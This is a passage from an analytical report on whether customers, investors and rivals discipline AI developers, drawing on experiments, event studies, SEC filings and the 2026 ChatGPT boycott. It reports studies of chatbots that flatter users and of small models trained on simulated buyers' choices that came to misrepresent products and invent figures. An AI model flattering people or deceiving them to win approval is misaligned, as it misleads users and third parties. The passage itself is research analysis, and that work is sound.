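The ordinary chatbot also moved people's choices away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made their answers somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Even the more sycophantic version did not push people further in that direction than when they decided alone.

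The results may differ partly because the conversations covered different subjects. Someone deciding on an investment wants useful information, while someone who has just described a fight with a sister may mostly want sympathy. The experiments also compared different amounts of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, so their experiment tested flattery well beyond what companies already sell. They suggest that today's models may already flatter users about as much as users like.

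If so, customers would stop a company from making its models much more sycophantic. This fits with OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update, though users in the company's own A/B test had seemed to like it. But customers would also punish a company for making its models much less sycophantic than they are now, at least for personal advice. Customers would therefore keep flattery at the level they enjoy, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this level is best for them.

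### Training a model to win customers

A developer can also build customers' preferences into a model directly, by training it on the answers that they choose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The title is their name for competitive success that comes at the cost of alignment. The procedure had four steps:

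1. The model received a factual source and wrote two messages based on it. The source was a description of an electronics product, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and the message was a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a social media post. The instructions told the model to stay faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers compared the two messages and picked one, giving their reasons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all of them, using a short biography for each.
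3. The researchers trained the model to produce messages like the one that most of the audience had picked. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained model competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new sources. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception and other problems.

These are some of the results with text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model wins against the untrained one, so 50% means no improvement.

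| Task and problem | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the problem, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
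| Social media: figures not in the source | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist language in campaign speeches and encouraged unsafe behavior more often in social media posts. Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after training.

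Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With text feedback, Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Three checks of the untrained model's pitches gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this increase could easily be noise. The near-tripling of Qwen's invented figures on social media is much harder to attribute to noise.

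The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, instead of a biography, training still increased misrepresentation by 18% and populism by 19% on average. It produced no average change in invented figures in campaign speeches, and it slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behavior.

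The simulated customers never received the product. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer who received a plastic case might return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. Klein and Leffler argue that this later loss of business keeps sellers honest, but the simulation leaves it out. The experiment therefore shows what a company gets if it trains only on purchase decisions. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

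A simulated audience may also prefer things that people don't, such as text that resembles its own. To check this, El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of their choices, close to the simulated result. This suggests that the persuasive skill carries over to humans, at least for sales. The experiment didn't measure whether buyers would have been happy with their purchases a month later.

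Some of these messages would never cause disappointment that the developer hears about. A voter who believes an invented statistic in a campaign speech may never learn that it was false. OpenAI seems to have recognized that elections carry a special risk. Its service rejected the researchers' attempt to repeat the campaign training on GPT-4o-mini, though it allowed the same training for sales and social media.

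### A race between two people in a laboratory

Competitive pressure on a developer comes from its rivals as well as its customers' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies racing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

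Playing Unsafe put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The formulas in the paper give the following expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

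| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, a player earns more by making the same choice as their rival, whether that is Safe or Unsafe. The "fear of missing out" race in Choi and colleagues' model has the same structure.

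Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, but that group had a very different mix of nationalities. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

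The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. The table covers only players who make the same choice every round, but a player can win by being only slightly ahead. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. It raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 99 in the most dangerous version, where the maximum risk is 90%.

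The rival's previous choice was a much better predictor of what players did. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A separate measure of risk tolerance, in which participants chose between gambles for real money, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. All of these patterns come from unplanned, exploratory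 analyses and do not establish cause and effect.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. It also had no customers or bystanders, and an Unsafe choice could directly injure only the player who made it. Players still chose it more than half the time. A company whose mistakes mostly hurt strangers would have even less reason to be careful. But a real company also has to consider its brand, employees and regulators, and it has far more than a few pounds at stake.

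If companies do copy each other in this way, market discipline would have to work quickly. A developer that sees a rival shorten its safety tests may shorten its own within weeks, while customers may take months to find out about either change.

### What buyers would pay for a safer product

A company can afford more safety if customers will pay extra for it. Economists often measure willingness to pay with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applied this method to ethical principles in AI systems. It argues that choice experiments give more reliable answers than other ways of asking people what they want, because they make people weigh one feature against another.

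This research covers privacy more than safety testing. Jennifer Zou's survey for the company Profound, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), covered 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

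Respondents' choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount they would pay to avoid human review rose to $15.24. These are substantial sums for a subscription, but respondents didn't have to spend any money, and the calculation leaves out cases where people chose neither plan.

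In practice, only 18% of the same people had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. This difference was about twice as large as the difference associated with one more point of concern on a five-point scale.

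Zou concludes that people mainly lack information rather than motivation. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because people who care more about privacy are more likely to look up the policy.

People seem willing to pay for certainty. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff (2026)*, participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid across the whole sample was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who used the personalized AI tended to bid more than that. A real certificate would probably be worth less, because no auditor can promise that a company will never leak data, let alone that a model will never do anything dangerous.

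Trust in AI may affect whether people subscribe more than it affects how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about handing tasks over to AI agents. Each step up in trust in AI was associated with about 50% higher odds of saying they would pay a monthly fee. Among those willing to pay something, trust did not predict how much. If trust in a particular company works the same way, a company would lose subscribers after a scandal rather than have to cut its prices.

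Yet the most trusted company does not necessarily have the most customers. In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both assistants for trustworthiness put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, against 58% for ChatGPT. This may be partly because trust in Claude came mostly from using it. Of the people who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. People who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it.

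A better test would make people spend their own money. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to do this for AI subscriptions. Participants state the most they would pay for a week's access to each of four assistants, and the researchers then pick one assistant at random. If the participant's bid for that assistant is at least as high as the researchers' cost, the participant buys access at that cost. Otherwise, there is no sale. Since the bid can't change the price, participants do best by stating what the subscription is worth to them.

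Researchers could use this procedure to sell two versions of the same assistant, one of which had passed independent safety tests. The choice of tests would matter a great deal. Privacy protects the customer who pays for it, so a high price for privacy is weak evidence of what customers would pay for tests that mostly protect other people, such as tests of whether the assistant would help with biological weapons.

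### Not seeing a problem and not minding it

A customer may buy a worse product because they can't see its fault, or may know about the fault and want the product anyway. Sales figures look the same in both cases, but the remedies are different.

The buyer of the imaginary silicone watch case simply lacks information. An accurate label, an independent test or a few angry reviews would turn that buyer away, and the seller would then lose money by lying. The people who didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations may be in a similar position. In such cases, publishing better information could strengthen market discipline.

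Information about a chatbot's behavior affects customers' choices much less when the behavior harms someone else. An ordinary customer may disapprove of scams but still prefer a chatbot that will write scam letters if it is cheaper or refuses fewer harmless requests. Publishing how often the chatbot writes such letters would help regulators and journalists, but it might not reduce the company's sales much.

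Flattery is harder to classify. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so many of them apparently did not realize it was flattering them. Cheng's team suggests that people might lose their taste for flattery if they recognized it, much as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. But the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment had tried all three chatbots, and those who picked the flattering one mostly valued it because it made them feel understood.

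The chatbots in that experiment had no labels, so repeating it with each one clearly described as agreeing with the user, staying neutral or challenging the user would help separate the two explanations. If far fewer than 54.6% then chose the flattering chatbot, companies could compete on honesty once users could recognize it. If the share barely changed, a company that wanted to give franker advice would have to accept that some of its customers would prefer flattery.

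## Share prices and company filings after failures

Unlike the people in these experiments, who had little to lose, investors can lose a lot when a listed company's product fails in public. The fall in the company's share price on the day of the news roughly reflects investors' estimate of the profit it will lose as customers leave (q × V in the earlier formula), plus the cost of any fines, lawsuits and repairs.

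### How an event study works

An *event study* compares what a share price did when some news came out with what it would probably have done otherwise. Researchers usually estimate the second part like this:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its average daily gain or loss when the market doesn't move. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected return. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, estimated α and β for each company from the 260 trading days that ended two days before an announcement. They then added up the abnormal returns over three days, starting the day before the announcement in case the news had leaked.

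Suppose a company worth $50 billion admits that its chatbot gave thousands of customers wrong advice about refunds. Its shares tend to move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market (β = 1.2), and their expected return is zero when the market is flat (α = 0). The market falls 1% on the day of the admission.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected return | 0 + 1.2 × (−1%) | −1.2% |
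| Actual return | observed | −4.2% |
| Abnormal return | −4.2% − (−1.2%) | −3.0% |
| Abnormal loss | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fines and compensation | subtract | $400 million |
| Repair costs | subtract | $300 million |
| Reputational penalty | what remains | $800 million |

The reputational penalty is the share-price loss that remains after researchers subtract the known costs, so it includes any cost they overlook. Investors may expect lawsuits that nobody has filed yet, or lower profits because the company has to stop doing something lucrative. Armour and colleagues checked for the effect of lost profits by comparing misconduct that had clearly raised profits with misconduct that hadn't, and found no significant difference in the share-price losses.

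A leak causes the opposite error. If investors heard rumors a week earlier, part of the fall happened before the three days began, so the estimate is too small.

A fall in one company's share price is weak evidence, because many shares move by 1% or 2% on days with no news. Researchers therefore average over many cases and test whether chance alone could easily have produced the result.

### Fraud, mis-selling and pollution

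Companies caught in accounting fraud lose far more from reputational damage than from legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, news of the misconduct cost a company 38% of its market value. About a quarter of that loss was the correction of a share price that false accounts had inflated, and about 9% of the loss reflected expected legal penalties. The other two-thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

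Reputational loss here includes both lost sales and the higher prices that lenders and suppliers charge a company they have stopped trusting. Losses were larger for companies that depended more on unwritten promises to the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

But these figures cover only companies that were caught. They also come from cases where market discipline is more likely to work, because the companies deceived investors, whose trading sets the share price. An investor who can't trust a company's accounts has a much more obvious reason to sell than one who learns that the company harmed a stranger.

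Armour and colleagues tested that difference in Britain, where conditions were unusually good for an event study. Between 2001 and 2011, British financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it ended, then announced the offense, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholders rarely sued afterwards, so investors had few later costs to estimate. From 341 cases, the researchers kept the 40 that involved listed companies, gave exact payments, and had no earlier leak or other news to confuse the result.

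Across all 40, the reputational penalty averaged 1.41% of the company's value, about nine times the average fine. If we count compensation along with the fine, the ratio falls to about five.

Nearly all of this loss came from the 26 cases in which a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. The other 14 companies had harmed third parties, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering. Their shares rose very slightly, although their fines were larger relative to company value than those in the first group.

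Those 14 cases can't rule out a penalty for third-party harm of around 2%, judging by the reported statistics. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers brought back cases they had excluded. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which had no obvious victim. A company that had visibly injured many strangers might have fared worse.

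Most of pollution's visible victims aren't the polluter's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant value after breaking environmental laws, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Mirova, an asset manager, puts the average fall at 1.69% when the first allegation appeared, in its summary of the research of the same title. The research covered 478 violations but had fines or damages for only 148, so the comparison with legal penalties covers a minority of the cases.

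Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed its result. They then applied the same analysis to more recent cases and found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them.

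| Misconduct | Who bore the harm | Average fall in share value | Reputational penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting fraud, US | Investors | 38% | Over 7.5 times legal penalties |
| Financial misconduct, UK | Customers or investors | 2.6% | About 7.5 times fines and compensation |
| Financial misconduct, UK | Third parties | None | None detected |
| Environmental violations | Mostly third parties | 1.7% at first allegation | None detected |

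A chatbot that helps a fraudster write scam letters is a lot like a bank that lets criminals launder money. If investors treat the two alike, a developer would lose little market value over the letters unless a court or regulator made it pay. Pollution cases show that legal penalties can reduce a company's value, since investors marked down polluters by roughly what the law would cost them. They also show that fixed fines deter companies less as they grow, and some AI developers belong to companies worth trillions of dollars.

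### When a loss might be noise

Like AI failures, cyberattacks are technical and often embarrassing, and customers can't easily judge a company's defenses beforehand. Earlier event studies had mostly concluded that attacks reduce a company's value. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) re-examined this using news about 119 listed North American companies from 2012 to 2022, and found an average abnormal return of −0.89% over three days. The result was significant well beyond the 1% level with the standard calculation, but was no longer significant after they corrected for two biases.

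The first bias arises because share prices are often more volatile when there is news. A researcher who measures volatility in the quiet months beforehand will underestimate how much prices can move by chance during the event.

The second arises because similar companies' shares move together. For example, if abnormal returns across 100 attacks have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the cases are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.3 points. An average fall of 0.89% is then about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real effect. But if each pair of cases has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises to about 0.73 points, and the same fall could easily be chance.

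So the attacks may still have cost these companies money, but the average across all of them isn't good evidence that they did. Another version of the study, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues' *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, reaches the same conclusion.

Data breaches cost companies 1.3% on average, and attacks on health companies cost 5.21%, but ransomware had no clear effect. These results fit the British ones reasonably well, since a data breach often exposes customers' information.

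Both biases probably matter for AI. A few very large technology companies account for many of the known incidents, their shares tend to move together, and news about one AI company often affects the others.

### Event studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures led to the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

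The top and bottom of that ranking are roughly what we'd expect if investors were thinking about customers. A customer who gets a wrong answer may notice and leave. An unfair hiring tool mostly harms job applicants, but the customer is the employer, who may never learn that the tool was unfair. The ranking doesn't measure how investors would react to neglected safety tests, because every case in the sample is a failure that became public, and "safety" in a study of service failures probably means harm from a service already in use.

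The sample also consists of companies whose AI services failed, a much broader group than companies that develop advanced models. It could include a shop with a faulty chatbot. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop's share price may fall while the developer's stays the same.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), a much smaller study, reports a much larger loss. It found that AI incidents at five US financial firms led to an average short-term loss of 21%, with a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. With only five firms, one large loss can account for most of the average. For example, a loss of 80% at one firm and about 6% at each of the others would produce the same figure. The study also covers firms that use AI in finance, so the result wouldn't carry over to AI developers even if the sample were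 larger.

Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined US companies' share prices around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which made the promise and risks of AI much more prominent. Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the worst existing ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for data privacy and security had the strongest link to returns.

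Analysts didn't change their profit forecasts for badly rated companies relative to well-rated ones, but insurance against a sharp fall in the badly rated companies' shares became more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to demand more compensation for the risk of an AI-related disaster. Badly rated companies also did worse when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which many people linked to a dispute over safety.

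If this is right, companies that are careless with AI face a small penalty in advance, because a lower share price makes it more expensive for them to raise money. But I put limited weight on it as evidence about developers.

 

Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies so that the results would reflect the use of AI rather than its development. Each test also relies on a single date, so anything else that hurt poorly rated companies in those two weeks could explain part of the gap.

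In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asks whether investors care about some kinds of AI risk more than others. A risk is *priced* if investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted them into topics and matched the topics to seven categories of risk. Shen was able to build a usable daily measure of news for four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then measured how strongly each US share's price moved with unexpected changes in each kind of news.

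Only misinformation news was reliably linked to differences in share returns. The shares that responded most positively to it earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that responded least, after adjustment for other known risks. But the biggest peaks in "misinformation" news were mostly about AI policy, such as the EU AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets the result as investors responding to how clear the rules for AI looked. This is evidence that regulation matters to share prices, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of chatbots that make things up.

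Shen's category for system safety and failures produced no usable measure, so the study couldn't test it. A null result wouldn't have shown that failures cost companies nothing. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can mostly ignore the risk that a particular one has an accident, so that risk may earn no extra return even if the accident would be very expensive for the company. The sample covers US shares in general, and AI developers are a tiny part of it.

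### Alphabet after Bard and Gemini

Two well-known share price falls involve an AI developer, Google's parent company Alphabet. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement for Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. On February 8, the day the error made the news, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1% that day, so most of Alphabet's loss was not part of a general market decline.

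One wrong fact about a telescope probably did not cause the whole $100 billion loss in market value. Microsoft had shown a new version of Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before, and Google's own presentation on the 8th disappointed many viewers. Investors had good reason to worry that Google was falling behind in search, its most profitable business. If that was the main cause, the share price fell because Google looked slow as well as because its chatbot was wrong. A company that wanted to avoid a similar fall could have concluded that it should check its chatbot more carefully, or that it should release the next one sooner.

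The second fall came a year later, after Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google paused the feature on Thursday, February 22, 2024, but its share price didn't fall sharply until the following Monday, when it dropped more than 4%. With a single case, the result of an event study can depend on the dates chosen. A three-day window centered on the pause would have ended on Friday and missed the fall, while one centered on Monday would have shown a large loss.

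Neither fall lasted long. Alphabet's shares returned to their earlier price about two months after the Bard error, although the wider market hadn't risen in between. They recovered about three weeks after the Gemini controversy, helped by reports that Apple was considering Gemini for the iPhone. Both failures were highly visible, but the recoveries make it hard to argue that either did serious harm to Alphabet's reputation with investors. They don't prove that the original losses were mistaken, because good news can offset lasting damage.

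### What companies tell investors about AI risks

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These filings are further evidence of which failures companies expect to cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks described in the filings with what actually went wrong.

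The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that supplied or used the AI systems involved. They used Anthropic's Claude models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and checked samples by hand. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company named that type of risk by its next regular filing or reported the incident directly.

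In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk, so the incident counted as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards.

Half of all the incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed, but the share varied enormously with the kind of harm.

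| Kind of harm | Disclosed, all years | Disclosed, earlier period | Disclosed, since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System failures: errors, unreliable performance, security flaws | 67% | 39% (2016–19) | 81% |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 40% | 15% (before 2024) | 97% |
| Social system harms: disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, concentration of power | 2% | 1% (before 2024) | 4% |

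The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had warned in advance of the relevant type of risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and none. The gap was much smaller when the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, so differences in which companies had which incidents don't fully explain it.

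Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose data leaks can complain, sue or leave, whereas no particular person can sue over a general decline in the quality of public information. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of fraud incidents. Many of these incidents involved scammers using a platform to reach victims, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

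The second row of the table shows that this can change. Discrimination and toxic content often harm people who aren't customers, yet since 2024 companies have disclosed nearly all incidents of this kind. The increase followed ChatGPT's release and coincided with new rules in Europe and the United States, and the data can't separate their effects. Companies may also be disclosing more because their lawyers are better informed, more than because their behavior has improved.

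The comparison favors the companies because one general sentence about inaccurate AI output is enough to cover every later incident of that type. It also can't show whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost the company didn't report. Even a serious incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon or Apple, which could be why both rarely disclosed the relevant risks.

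### Why disclosure is not a penalty

A company loses nothing by writing that its AI might make mistakes. It may gain some protection, because investors who were warned will find it harder to claim that the company misled them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Tianqi Jiang and coauthors, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Perhaps investors had allowed for the danger in advance, so the share price was already lower, or perhaps the warning made the incident seem normal. Either way, a company that wants its share price to fall less on the day of a failure has a reason to list more risks, whether or not it reduces any of them.

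Long lists of risks can also become uninformative. Before 2011, companies that warned about cybersecurity were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity warnings, companies began to include them regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. Something similar may be happening with AI, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

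Companies rarely revise the risk warnings in their filings after AI incidents. Only about 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to make a change that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. When they disclosed the risk behind an AI failure, they mostly described the harm to themselves, such as lost revenue or legal liability, without mentioning the people it might hurt.

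Disclosure can still change behavior when it is specific and somebody acts on it. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish safety records in their financial filings. Customers and regulators can do much less with an entry such as "our AI may produce inaccurate results" than with a count of injuries at a named mine.

### Developers without a share price

Event studies need daily share prices, which privately held companies don't have. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money or lets staff sell shares, which may happen months apart. By then, the effect of a safety scandal is hard to separate from the effects of new products, new revenue and the general mood about AI. A higher valuation after a scandal doesn't show that the scandal was harmless, because the valuation might have risen further without it.

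Allmendinger and colleagues could include only companies registered with the SEC, which left out some of the most important developers. They linked OpenAI, which was unregistered, to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also among the unregistered companies with the most incidents. Once a developer registers to sell shares to the public, it has to describe its material risks, which should at least show whether it considers a loss of trust a serious threat to its business.

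Researchers could look at the share prices of a private developer's backers instead, but any effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $400 billion, and a scandal reduces the developer's value by 10%. The backer loses $10 billion, or about 0.3% of its own value, which is less than its shares might move on an ordinary day.

News about a private developer can have a clearer effect on companies it competes with. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes how the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic announced new tools for legal work. Investors seem to have expected tougher competition for publishers and legal software companies. The consultancy warns that such spillovers can distort event studies. For example, if bad news about one developer lowers share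 prices across the technology sector, it also lowers the market index, so the developer's own abnormal loss looks smaller than it was.

It is uncertain whether a safety failure at one AI company would raise or lower its rivals' share prices. They might rise if investors expect customers to switch to the rivals, or fall if investors expect people to trust all AI companies less.

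## How many customers leave, and for how long

Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do. In late February 2026, OpenAI's customers had an unusually clear reason to leave and a well-known rival to switch to, so their response is a fairly direct test of those expectations.

### The Pentagon dispute and the boycott

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on protections against monitoring civilians and against automated attacks on people, according to a summary by the software company Larridin. The Pentagon dropped Claude, and on February 27 OpenAI announced a deal that would effectively replace it with ChatGPT in classified systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the contract's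 value at up to $200 million.

OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater", according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to how the government had treated Anthropic and called Anthropic's exclusion a "very bad decision", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (2026).

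A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel ChatGPT since January. It originally objected to an OpenAI executive's donation to a political group supporting President Trump, and to US immigration authorities' use of a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model. The Pentagon deal brought the campaign far more attention.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, up from 124th a month earlier.

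On March 2, Altman said OpenAI had rushed the announcement and would amend the contract. The new wording barred intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the systems unless the contract was changed again. OpenAI kept the deal. Some of its staff had also objected, so the amendment wasn't necessarily a response to lost customers.

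The protest continued after the amendment. In a later Sensor Tower analysis, *State of AI 2026*, Huang (2026) reports that weekly uninstalls peaked at about 200% above the app's average during the week of March 9–15.

### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

Almost four times as many people uninstalled ChatGPT on that Saturday as on the Friday. Lee gives the percentage but not the number of people. If, hypothetically, one US user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, then about four in 1,000 deleted it on Saturday and the other 996 kept it.

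Tech Digest compared the 295% with a "typical 9% day-over-day uninstall rate". The 9% is the average change in uninstalls from one day to the next, not the share of users who delete the app each day. That average can be positive even when uninstalls aren't growing. For example, if uninstalls rise by 50% one day and fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the two changes average about +8%.

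Comparing uninstalls over several days with the app's normal level is more useful. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days, and the peak week in March was about as high. If they stayed that high for all 16 days from February 28 to March 15, the protest added roughly as many uninstalls as the app would normally get in 32 days. At a hypothetical normal rate of one user in 1,000 per day, that would be about 3% of the app's US users.

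Counting app deletions could overstate how many people left ChatGPT. Someone who deletes the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app a week later, and others may have stopped using ChatGPT long before they deleted it. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription.

Daily use of ChatGPT fell much less than one might expect from the uninstall figure. The number of daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but many people use a work tool less at weekends. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday.

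The App Store ranking mostly reflects recent downloads, so Claude's first place doesn't mean it had more users than ChatGPT. Lee estimated that ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. According to Huang, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to March 5.

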